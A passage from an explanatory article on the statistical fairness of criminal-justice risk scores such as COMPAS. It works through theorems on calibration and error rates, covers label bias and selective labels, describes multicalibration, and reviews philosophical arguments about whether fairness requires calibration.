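where F₂ is the false positive rate when everyone with s₂ or more has the high-risk label, and so on. At the lowest cutoff, A's false positive rate is 3.2 percentage points below B's. At the middle cutoff it is 18.4 points above, and at the highest it is 0.8 points above. With steps of 23, 3 and 23, the three differences contribute −0.737, 0.553 and 0.184, which add up to zero. The new scale puts a tiny step where the gap between the groups is large. Apart from adding a constant or changing the unit, no other scale balances both averages in this table.

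A court that labels the top two scores high-risk would still have false positive rates of 39.6 per cent in A and 21.2 per cent in B, so ProPublica's complaint would apply as much as before.

Converting the scores to probabilities also brings the imbalance back. If 0, 23, 26 and 49 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, non-reoffenders average 0.417 in group A and 0.385 in group B, the same averages that the original scores gave after conversion. The conversion makes any group-calibrated score well-calibrated within groups, so the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues applies again.

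*The Pokémon Theorem* mentions a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that requires a weaker condition than well-calibration. The conflict arises even if the scores are wrong, provided that each group's average score differs from its base rate by the same amount. Adding 0.05 to everyone's probability therefore does not remove the conflict.

### Equal distributions instead of equal averages

A stronger kind of balance requires reoffenders to have the same distribution of scores in each group, and likewise for non-reoffenders. For example, if 10 per cent of A's reoffenders score 1, then 10 per cent of B's must too. This is equivalent to equal error rates at every cutoff. Relabelling the scores cannot achieve it, because it does not change the share of people at each score.

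Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this kind of balance conflicts with group calibration itself. Their theorem has three premises:

- Y is independent of G given S, which is group calibration.
- S is independent of G given Y, which is equal distributions.
- No score settles the outcome, so at every score some people reoffend and some do not.

G is therefore independent of S and Y together, so the two groups have the same base rate and the same distribution of scores. The main version of the theorem also assumes that both groups have members at every score, but a version in an appendix does not.

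In their proof, S, Y and G are points, and a line joins any two that are directly related. The first premise requires every path from Y to G to pass through S, and the second requires every path from S to G to pass through Y. No path to G can satisfy both rules, so G is not connected to S or Y.

The contradiction can also be found by counting. If n_g(s) is the share of group g with score s, the share of that group's reoffenders with score s is c(s)n_g(s)/π_g. Under group calibration c(s) is the same for A and B, so equal shares among reoffenders require

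n_A(s) / n_B(s) = π_A / π_B.

The same argument for non-reoffenders requires the ratio to be (1 − π_A) / (1 − π_B). In the two-group table, A would need 1.08 times as many people as B at each score to match the reoffenders, and 0.92 times as many to match the non-reoffenders. When the base rates differ, a single score with an uncertain outcome makes it impossible to match both.

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues combines a stronger form of calibration with a weaker form of balance. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the possibilities are:

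| | Equal average scores for each outcome | Equal distributions of scores for each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Group calibration | Possible for some populations | Impossible |
| Well-calibration within groups | Impossible | Impossible |

Reich and Vijaykumar point out that S can also be a yes-or-no label, in which case their theorem gives much the same conflict as Chouldechova's identity.

### When error rates must differ at every cutoff

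A court usually applies one cutoff, or perhaps two, so it may not care whether error rates match at every cutoff. The independence theorem shows only that they must differ at some cutoff. Camp proves a stronger result for scores with a *monotone likelihood ratio*, where the share of one group with a given score, divided by the share of the other group with that score, never falls as the score rises. If such a score is also monotonically calibrated and the base rates differ, the error rates differ at every cutoff that labels some people high-risk and others low-risk.

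This example keeps the reoffending rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent but changes the numbers of people. Group A now has 10, 20, 30 and 40 people at the four scores, and group B has 40, 30, 20 and 10. The ratio of people in A to people in B rises from 0.25 to 0.67, 1.5 and 4. The base rates are 60 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B.

| Scores labelled high-risk | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | High-risk who reoffend, A | High-risk who reoffend, B |
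|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 3.3% | 46.7% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 80% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 20% | 64.4% | 53.3% |

With the middle cutoff, 20 of A's 40 non-reoffenders are labeled high-risk, compared with 10 of B's 60. Among reoffenders, 10 of A's 60 and 20 of B's 40 are labeled low-risk. In every row, as the theorem requires, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives, fewer false negatives, and a reoffending rate among people labeled high-risk that is at least as high as the other group's. Someone looking at false positives would conclude that the score is too harsh on A, while someone looking at the last two columns would conclude that it is too harsh on B.

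To see why this happens, look only at the non-reoffenders. The share of A's non-reoffenders at a score, divided by the share of B's, is

[n_A(s) / n_B(s)] × [(1 − π_B) / (1 − π_A)],

because group calibration makes the factor 1 − c(s) cancel. The second bracket is the same at every score, so the ratio among non-reoffenders also rises with the score. Each group's shares add up to 100 per cent, so a rising ratio has to start below 1 and end above it. A's non-reoffenders are then more concentrated at the top of the scale, and a larger share of them is above any cutoff. The same reasoning for reoffenders gives A the lower false negative rate.

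In this argument, monotonic calibration is needed only to identify which group has more false positives. If a higher score means a higher risk, the group concentrated at high scores must have the higher base rate. If the score were reversed, the groups' error rates would still differ, but the group with the lower base rate would have more false positives.

Camp also shows how large the gaps must be. At every such cutoff, at least one of the following holds:

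- B's false negative rate is at least π_A / π_B times A's.
- A's false positive rate is at least (1 − π_B) / (1 − π_A) times B's.

The cutoff determines which bound is guaranteed. If the share of A's members with the cutoff score is no larger than B's, the same is true at every lower score, and the first bound follows. If A's share is at least as large as B's, the same is true at every higher score, and the second bound follows. In the example, both bounds are 1.5, and both ratios are 3 at the middle cutoff.

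The average score among non-reoffenders equals the lowest score plus the sum of each step between scores multiplied by the false positive rate at that cutoff. If A has the higher false positive rate at every cutoff, its non-reoffenders therefore have the higher average on any increasing scale, and the same goes for its reoffenders. With scores of 1 to 4, non-reoffenders average 2.5 in A and 1.67 in B. On the scale 0, 23, 26 and 49, the gap between these averages is 12.5 points. That scale balanced the original two-group table only because the ratio of A to B there goes from 1 to 0.43, then to 2.33, then back to 1.

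### Whether real scores fit the theorem

Camp checked the premises in ProPublica's data. The COMPAS deciles were approximately group-calibrated by race, and the rearrest rate approximately rose with the score. The share of Black defendants who received a given score, divided by the share of white defendants who received it, also rose with the score. With the base rates in ProPublica's counts, the false negative rate should then be at least 1.31 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, or the false positive rate at least 1.25 times as high for Black defendants. At ProPublica's cutoff the actual ratios were 1.7 and 1.9, so both bounds hold. Camp expected this because similar shares of Black and white defendants had a score of 5.

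Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, looked for the same pattern in four settings: loan default, recidivism as measured by COMPAS, contraband found in police stops, and passing the bar exam. Their test of whether decision-makers hold two groups to different standards relies on this pattern. For each setting, they estimated people's risks and plotted the minority's share of the people at each risk level, which rises or falls steadily if and only if the likelihood ratio does. In all four, the pattern held approximately, but not exactly, when they compared Black and white people and when they compared Hispanic and white people.

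Those risks are estimates. Lenders, for example, can observe repayment only among the people they lent to. This matters less for Camp's theorem, which needs the pattern in the scores and not in people's true risks, so anyone with the scores can check for it. An approximate pattern doesn't guarantee a gap at every cutoff, but a small dip in the ratio at one score will often leave the gap in place, because an error rate counts people across many scores.

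Gaebler and Goel expect the pattern when risk is about equally hard to predict in each group. It can fail when one group's risks are more spread out. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The bank lends to 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of the other, and 62 per cent of borrowers in the first group repay, compared with 67 per cent in the second. With a single cutoff and a monotone likelihood ratio, the group that gets more loans could not have the lower repayment rate. It does in this example because the other group has more people with very high and very low chances of repaying.

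Given how the scores were distributed, a shared COMPAS cutoff was therefore bound to produce unequal error rates across racial groups. Camp warns against using this to justify not checking a tool for harm, or to set an acceptable range for the gaps in error rates.

### Changing the scores to get equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar nevertheless constructed scores for Broward County that are well-calibrated within each race and give equal error rates at one shared cutoff. This is consistent with Camp's theorem because they changed who gets which score, which changed the likelihood ratio.

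Their construction starts from the labels. Take the two groups from the last example and a court that detains people with a risk of at least 50 per cent. Label all of A's 4s high-risk, along with a random 44 per cent of A's 3s. In B, label all the 4s and 3s and a random 56 per cent of the 2s. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 33.3 per cent and a false negative rate of 33.3 per cent. Next, give each person a new score equal to the reoffending rate of people with the same label in the same group:

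| | New score with the high-risk label | New score with the low-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Group B | 0.57 | 0.25 |

These scores are well-calibrated within groups by construction. Both high-risk scores are above 0.5 and both low-risk scores are below it, so a court that applies its usual cutoff to everyone will reproduce the labels.

The last step doesn't always work. If B's high-risk people had reoffended at a rate of 45 per cent, their score would have been 0.45 and the court would have released them. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of labels can come from a calibrated score with cutoff t exactly when, in each group, people labelled high-risk reoffend at a rate of at least t and people labelled low-risk at a rate below t. For equal error rates, the first condition is hardest to meet in the group with the lower base rate, π_L, and the second in the group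 with the higher one, π_H. In terms of the shared error rates, the conditions are

(1 − FNR) / FPR ≥ [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − π_L) / π_L]

and

(1 − FPR) / FNR > [(1 − t) / t] × [π_H / (1 − π_H)].

In the example, both left-hand sides equal 2 and both right-hand sides equal 1.5. The available facts must also predict well enough for both groups to reach the chosen error rates, so better data makes a solution easier to find.

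Some solutions are useless. If the cutoff is above both base rates, a toolmaker can give everyone their group's base rate as a score. Nobody is then labeled high-risk, so the error rates are trivially equal. A cutoff below both base rates allows a solution in which everybody is labeled high-risk. The conditions rule something out only when the cutoff lies between the base rates. Reich and Vijaykumar note that when one kind of error is far worse than the other, only the trivial solutions remain.

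Using only two scores per group discards a lot of information, so their full method has another stage. After choosing the error rates, it searches for the most accurate calibrated scores that produce them. In the example, A's scores could be 0.8, 0.6, 0.49 and 0.2, and B's could be 0.8, 0.51, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean squared error would be 0.204, slightly worse than the original scores' 0.20.

The new scores have no monotone likelihood ratio, since only members of A score 0.49 or 0.6 and only members of B score 0.4 or 0.51. They meet the requirement that equal scores mean equal risks partly because the other group has no members at those four scores. The average scores are also still unequal, as the Kleinberg theorem implies. Non-reoffenders average 0.51 in A and 0.34 in B, a slightly wider gap than before. The relabelled scale of 0, 23, 26 and 49 had the opposite result, with equal averages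 and unequal error rates.

#### The COMPAS application

Reich and Vijaykumar used the same 6,150 defendants as Chouldechova. They first replaced each decile with the observed rate for defendants of the same race in that decile. They then set the cutoff at 0.54 to match ProPublica's division between low and high risk. This cutoff implies that one kind of error is 1.17 times as bad as the other. They coded not reoffending as the positive outcome, so the cutoff is apparently a 54 per cent chance of not reoffending, or a 46 per cent risk of reoffending. That risk lies between the two races' base rates of 39 and 51 per cent, where equal error rates and calibration are not guaranteed to be compatible. They report finding a solution that equalised the error rates while keeping the scores calibrated for both races.

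This is consistent with the finding by Pleiss and colleagues that calibration is compatible with only one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates. Pleiss and colleagues based their error rates on average scores, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar only needed the right number of people on each side of one cutoff.

ProPublica's counts are enough for a rough version of the calculation using only the low and high labels. One solution is to relabel a random 15 per cent of the Black defendants labelled high as low, and a random 19 per cent of the white defendants labelled low as high, which changes the labels of a little over 300 people of each race.

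| | Original labels | Labels with equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black / white | 45% / 23% | 38% / 38% |
| False negative rate, Black / white | 28% / 48% | 38% / 38% |
| High-risk who were rearrested, Black / white | 63% / 59% | 63% / 51% |
| Low-risk who were rearrested, Black / white | 35% / 29% | 40% / 29% |
| Correct labels, everyone | 65.1% | 61.6% |

Each of the four rearrest rates under the new labels is above or below 46 per cent as its label requires, so calibrated scores could produce these labels. Using all ten deciles should reduce accuracy less, but the other drawbacks would remain.

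#### What equal error rates cost

With this method, the label's predictive values have to differ between the races. Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that a high label meant about the same thing for both races. This method preserves that property for the scores but not for the label, so a judge who looks only at the label would again have a reason to consider race.

The method also treats people with equal risks differently. In the worked example, about 17 members of A with a 60 per cent risk get a score of 0.49 and go free, while about 17 members of B with a 40 per cent risk get 0.51 and go to jail. The court applies the same cutoff to everyone, but the different treatment is now in the scores instead of the cutoff. A judge who had the original scores, or enough of the file to work them out, could tell that these people's new scores were misleading and would have reason to ignore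 them.

Most of the increase in loss seems to come from equalising error rates, and very little from calibration. Reich and Vijaykumar tested this on survey data with a hypothetical lender. They tried to give creditworthy people with more and less education the same chance of a loan, which raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Requiring calibrated scores as well left the loss at 0.532, and the mean squared error of the scores was 0.073, compared with 0.072 for the most accurate scores.

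The equality holds only at the cutoff the toolmaker intended. If a county chose a different one, the error rates would generally differ again. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version for a range of cutoffs. It gives nobody a score inside the range, so every cutoff within it produces the same labels. This makes the scores less accurate and a solution harder to find. It would also suit a tool like the PSA poorly, because each place that adopts the PSA decides what the scores should lead to.

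## How a score can meet both conditions and still treat a group unfairly

In the worked example of equal error rates, about 17 people with a 40 per cent risk went to jail and about 17 people with a 60 per cent risk went free, even though the scores were calibrated. Neither calibration condition prevents this, because both concern only the average reoffending rate among people who share a score, so a toolmaker can still give the same score to people with very different risks. Both conditions also depend on recorded outcomes, but the police miss many offences and nobody can observe what jailed people would have done if released.

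### Leaving out information

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants without appearing to. Black and white applicants from the same postal code default equally often, but most Black applicants live in postal codes with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by postal code alone, ignoring income and credit history. The score is group-calibrated, and the bank can use it to justify turning down nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have repaid. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. A designer could produce the same result by carelessly leaving out important predictors.

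A court that scored defendants by district could make the same mistake. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, and risk depends only on whether a person's criminal record is short or long.

| District | Record | Risk | People in A | People in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Short | 20% | 15 | 60 |
| North | Long | 60% | 5 | 20 |
| South | Short | 20% | 20 | 5 |
| South | Long | 60% | 60 | 15 |

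The tool gives everyone in the north a 1 and everyone in the south a 2. Among people who score 1, the reoffending rate is 30 per cent in both groups (6 of 20 in group A and 24 of 80 in group B). Among those who score 2, it is 50 per cent in both groups (40 of 80 in A and 10 of 20 in B). The score is therefore group-calibrated, and the reoffending rate rises with the score both within each group and overall.

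If the court detains everyone who scores 2, it holds 80 members of A and 20 members of B. It jails 20 people in A who each have a 20 per cent risk of reoffending, while 20 people in B with a 60 per cent risk stay free. Scoring by criminal record instead of district would lead the court to detain 65 people from A and 35 from B. Of those 100 people, 60 would reoffend if released, compared with 50 of the 100 detained under the district score. The district score is therefore harsher on A and prevents less crime.

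Corbett-Davies and Goel generalise the trick. A toolmaker can give some of a group's low-risk and high-risk members the same score, equal to their average risk, which pulls the group's scores towards its mean. In the two-group table, for instance, the toolmaker could give a 2 to B's fifteen 3s and fifteen of its 1s. Of these 30 people, 40 per cent reoffend, the same rate as for everyone else who scores 2, so the tool stays group-calibrated at every score that members of both groups receive. A court that detains 3s and 4s would now hold 25 members of B instead of 40. It would still hold A's 3s, who have the same 60 per cent risk as the 15 members of B it would no longer detain.

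Risk bands can also hide a double standard. A toolmaker can start the "high" band at a lower risk for one group than for another, with the cutoffs chosen so that people in the band reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The band is then calibrated, but it includes some members of one group while excluding equally risky members of the other. The parity rule for Broward County had this effect, although it was intended to be fair. It labelled non-white defendants high-risk from a score of 6 and white defendants from a score of 7.

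Using the same band edges for everyone usually breaks group calibration slightly. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that this error is limited, because members of any group in a higher band are always riskier on average than members of any group in a lower one. The two-point gap between men and women on COMPAS is therefore too large to be explained by rounding risks to deciles. And since shared edges usually cause some error, if broad bands are exactly calibrated for groups with quite different risks, that is a reason to ask how the toolmaker chose the edges.

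The remedy is to apply the single threshold that Corbett-Davies and Goel favour to risk estimates that use all the available information. An auditor can look for discarded information by checking whether some other fact predicts reoffending among people with the same score. In the southern district, for example, people who score 2 are three times as likely to reoffend if they have a long record. This check requires the case files but not the formula, so it would work even if the formula were secret.

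### When arrests are a poor record of crime

More information helps only if the tool predicts the right outcome. Courts care about offending, but toolmakers train and test their scores on arrests or convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the resulting error *label bias* and regard it as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

Suppose the police arrest 75 per cent of the people who reoffend in group A but only 50 per cent in group B, and make no wrongful arrests. A score could then have these rates:

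| Score | Rearrested, both groups | Reoffended, A | Reoffended, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 90% |

Each reoffending rate is the rearrest rate divided by the share of reoffenders whom the police arrest. The score meets both conditions for rearrest, but it overstates A's risk of reoffending relative to B's, even though reoffending still rises with the score within each group. A member of A who scores 3 is just as likely to reoffend as a member of B who scores 2, but a court with a cutoff at 3 would detain only the member of A. The court could not detect this problem from rearrest records, because rearrest rates at each score are the same in both groups.

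#### Which offences are affected

The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug offences. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared police records from 2017 to 2019 with a national survey of self-reported drug use. In about 70 per cent of the 2,083 counties with data, police recorded more than twice as many marijuana offences per day of use for Black people as for white people. Part of the gap reflects where people buy the drug. Among men aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, 35 per cent of Black users had last bought marijuana in public, compared with 20 per cent of white users. When Butcher and colleagues measured offences per day of buying in public instead, the share of counties with at least a twofold gap fell to 28 per cent.

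Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because the racial mix of people arrested for it roughly matches what victims report. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this idea on violent incidents known to the police in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. The share that led to an arrest was:

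| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Black offenders are less likely than white offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, the reverse of the pattern for marijuana. Much of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 per cent of offenders were Black, while in the Nashville area the figures were 54 and 57 per cent. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Either way, a statewide score calibrated to arrests for assault could understate the risk of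 Black defendants relative to white ones, and of people in Memphis relative to people in Nashville.

The share of rapes that led to an arrest was only about a quarter, and it barely differed by race. Rearrest rates therefore greatly understate how often sex offenders reoffend, even if they do so equally for each race.

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much unequal arrest rates could affect scores on four tools, including the PSA's general and violent scales. They calculated scores for 10,000 people with criminal records in Harris County, Texas, and compared Black and white people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records. The Black people's scores were higher by 0.5 to 2.8 per cent of each tool's range.

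Zilka and colleagues then tried to account for offences that never led to an arrest. They estimated each group's total offences by dividing its number of arrests by an arrest rate from national surveys. They assigned the missing offences to people at random, giving more to those who already had arrests for the same kind of crime. When they matched people on this partly simulated record, the gaps grew to between 4.5 and 11 per cent of the range. The PSA's gap was 7.1 per cent on the general scale and 4.7 per cent on the violent one. They think the general scale's sensitivity to drug and drink-driving arrests is a likely reason for its larger gap.

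These results changed little under the other assumptions tested, but they depend on simulated crimes and on applying national arrest rates to one county. They also compare people with similar past offending, so they are more direct evidence that arrest records distort a tool's inputs than that its scores are miscalibrated for future offending.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses label bias to argue that fairness constraints on COMPAS may seem to reduce accuracy only because researchers measure accuracy by rearrest, and that such constraints can correct distortions in the arrest data. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of how much accuracy is lost to fairness constraints. But whether a given constraint corrects the distortion depends on arrest rates that nobody knows well, and the figures for robbery and assault suggest that some adjustments in favour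 of Black defendants could make predictions of those offences worse.

#### Dropping a predictor

When a model is trained on a biased outcome, using less information can make it more accurate about offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If police catch three offences in ten there and one in ten elsewhere, three arrests suggest about 10 past offences for the first person and 30 for the second. The first person is probably less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score, when it should lower it.

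Let Y be offending, Y′ rearrest, X the facts already in the model and Z the fact that a designer might add. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, and

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

then leaving Z out never makes the squared error in predicting Y larger. In simulated data, adding neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrest. It made predictions of behaviour worse when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour.

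A designer can estimate the covariance with rearrest from data, but must make an assumption about how policing works to estimate the covariance with offending. Many common tools already leave out location. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a reason for this, though it holds only if where people live has little effect on whether they offend.

### When judges' decisions hide the outcome

Even a perfect record of crime would not show what detained people would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions censor the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict, a problem researchers call *selective labels*. If a judge uses information that the score leaves out, released people may differ from detained people with the same score.

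Here are 200 invented people who all have the same score:

| | Released | Released who reoffend | Detained | Detained who would have reoffended | Risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 36 (40%) | 10 | 6 (60%) | 42% |
| Group B | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50% |

Among the people released, the score is exactly group-calibrated. Among all defendants, the same score corresponds to a risk of 42 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B, so treating the groups alike is relatively harsh on A. Without assumptions about the people detained, a researcher could say only that the risk is between 36 and 46 per cent in A and between 20 and 70 per cent in B. The more people from a group the judge detains, the less a researcher can learn about that group from the data.

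Following people for longer reduces the problem. ProPublica counted each defendant's first two years outside jail, so it had outcomes for many people who were jailed before trial. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this reasonable but note that time in jail may itself make people more likely to offend.

Another solution uses differences between judges. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) studied New York City, where cases are assigned to bail judges almost at random. If one judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would therefore be close to the rate for all defendants. No judge is that lenient, so they looked at how misconduct rates changed with release rates and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

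They found that judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap remained when comparing defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. The people released were therefore not a uniform sample of each race, so a score calibrated among them may not be calibrated for everyone else. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical model, estimating wrongful detention rates of 39.7 per cent for white defendants and 51.4 per cent for Black defendants.

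In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) applied the same method to risk scores. A conventional algorithm trained on released defendants gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This gap is a failure of balance rather than calibration, and a group-calibrated score could show it too if base rates differ. To remove the gap, they estimated how much each input, such as prior felony convictions, differed by race among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and subtracted the difference.

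The new scores also had a 12.1 per cent lower mean squared error, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes. This result matters more for calibration, since it suggests that a model trained only on released people can be quite inaccurate for defendants as a whole. But the method uses race explicitly, which could expose a court to a claim of disparate treatment. Its measure of misconduct also includes rearrest, so the outcomes of people released by lenient judges show who would have been arrested, not necessarily who would have offended.

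### Groups within groups

A score can be calibrated by race and by sex and still fail for every combination of the two. Suppose 400 people have a score of 0.4, with 100 in each of these categories:

| | Women who reoffend | Men who reoffend | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| White | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The score overstates the risk of Black women and white men by 10 points and understates the risk of Black men and white women by the same amount. Wang and colleagues checked the Kentucky scores for Black and white people and, separately, for men and women, and such checks would miss this pattern. The Texas simulation gives some reason to expect such patterns in practice. Accounting for unrecorded crime widened the racial gap on the PSA's general scale by 8.3 per cent of the scale's range among men under 30 and by 1.7 per cent among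 women of the same age, although the estimate for women was very imprecise.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed *multicalibration* to protect groups like these. A designer chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. For every group in the collection and every score v, the average true risk of the group's members who score v must be within α of v, apart from small exceptions for rare scores. The collection might contain every group defined by up to four facts, such as Black women under 25 with no prior convictions. Multicalibration is a form of well-calibration, so applying it to COMPAS would require converting the deciles to probabilities first.

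Multicalibration also guards against scores that discard information, because its groups need not be defined by race or sex. In the district example, where the scores are 0.3 and 0.5, people with long records reoffend 60 per cent of the time, whichever score they have. The district score therefore fails multicalibration if the collection of groups includes people with long records.

#### The correction algorithm

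The algorithm starts with any set of scores and repeats three steps:

1. For each group and each score, compare the score with the reoffending rate of the group's members who have it.
2. If a gap is larger than the tolerance, move those people's scores to their reoffending rate.
3. Check all the groups again, since a correction for one group can upset another that overlaps with it.

In the table, the algorithm would lower the scores of Black women and white men to 0.3 and raise those of Black men and white women to 0.5. The mean squared error would fall from 0.24 to 0.23. Every correction reduces the error by the square of the gap multiplied by the share of people whose scores change, so the algorithm must eventually stop. This is also why requiring multicalibration lowers accuracy only slightly, unlike requiring equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing score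 has a multicalibrated counterpart with a squared error at most 6α higher.

The algorithm has to estimate reoffending rates from a limited number of records, and it uses the same records to find errors and to correct them. It could therefore end up correcting for accidents in the data. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add a little random noise to the estimates, using a technique from data privacy. The number of records that is enough for their algorithm grows in proportion to

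log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding groups is cheap, and going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Precision is expensive, since halving α multiplies the requirement by about 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8.

Even a simple check quickly runs short of data. Dividing the 6,150 Broward County defendants by race, sex, three age bands and ten deciles gives 120 cells with an average of 51 people each. That is too few to tell whether COMPAS is calibrated for young Black women, let alone to correct its scores.

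Computing time also limits the algorithm, which may have to search every group for errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a much faster method that works for all collections of groups would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe to be hard. Faster methods exist for some collections with a convenient structure.

They also acknowledge that multicalibration does not deal with unfair data. If the police arrest 75 per cent of reoffenders in one group and 50 per cent in another, scores of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 can match both groups' rearrest rates exactly. The algorithm would then correct nothing, even though the second group reoffends 1.5 times as often as the first at every score.

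## Does fairness require group calibration?

A group-calibrated score can still be unfair, as the court that scored defendants by district showed. Philosophers disagree about whether a score has to be group-calibrated to be fair. Some apply the word "fair" to the prediction, which is the number a tool gives a person, and others apply it to the decision a judge makes with that number.

### Coins and rooms

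The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the best-known defence of calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a fair prediction.

In Hedden's example, everyone gets a coin at random, with a label that gives its chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B, and an algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It gives each person the number on their label as a risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, the results are:

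| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predicted heads who get heads | 75% | 60% |
| Predicted tails who get heads | 12.5% | 40% |

Hedden's argument is:

1. The algorithm is perfectly fair to everyone, whichever room they are in.
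2. It violates ten of the eleven criteria, including equal error rates, balance for both classes and predictive parity.
3. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
4. Therefore none of the ten is necessary.

The violations arise because room A has clearer cases than room B. The usual impossibility theorems don't explain them, since the base rates are equal here. The example also counts against Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, which relied on predictive parity.

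The coins reveal much less about calibration. The scores are well-calibrated by design, because each label is the coin's true chance. No score occurs in both rooms, so group calibration has nothing to compare. Surviving this test does not make calibration necessary, and Hedden gives a separate argument for that:

1. If a score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, it is different evidence about their members.
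2. Giving people such scores seems to amount to treating them differently because of their group.
3. Fairness forbids treating people differently because of their group.
4. Therefore fairness requires a score to correspond to the same probability in each group.

The argument supports group calibration, not well-calibration, as Hedden accepts in a footnote. The footnote suggests that fairness may require only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group, and that matching the rate to the score is a matter of accuracy. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, mention the opposite view, that a tool which exaggerates everyone's risk equally is arguably unfair too. If so, the complaint is about being judged too harshly, rather than more harshly than another group.

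A variant of the coin example is a problem for step 2. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 per cent chance. If the rooms are equally full, an algorithm that ignores rooms can do no better than give everyone a score of 0.2, which then corresponds to a different rate of heads in each room. To calibrate the scores, the algorithm must use room membership. Hedden raises this case and is inclined to keep calibration and let the algorithm do so. But an algorithm that gives everyone the same score does not seem to treat people differently because of their group.

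Another objection is to the claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. The philosopher Lily Hu, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it predicts perfectly. A score of 7 might correspond to the same reoffending rate for Black and white defendants but to different rates for defendants with and without a job. A defender of calibration can reply that only socially significant groups matter. This is plausible, but then equal evidence is not the whole reason for wanting calibration, because something else has to explain why race matters and employment does not.

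### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's argument about coins but deny that it applies to COMPAS:

1. A probability about a person can come from that person's own history or from data about other people.
2. The coin's label belongs to the first kind, because it describes only that person's coin.
3. Recidivism scores belong to the second kind, because nobody can release a defendant a thousand times and count the results.
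4. Judging people by what others have done is wrong unless something justifies it, because people have a claim to be treated as individuals.
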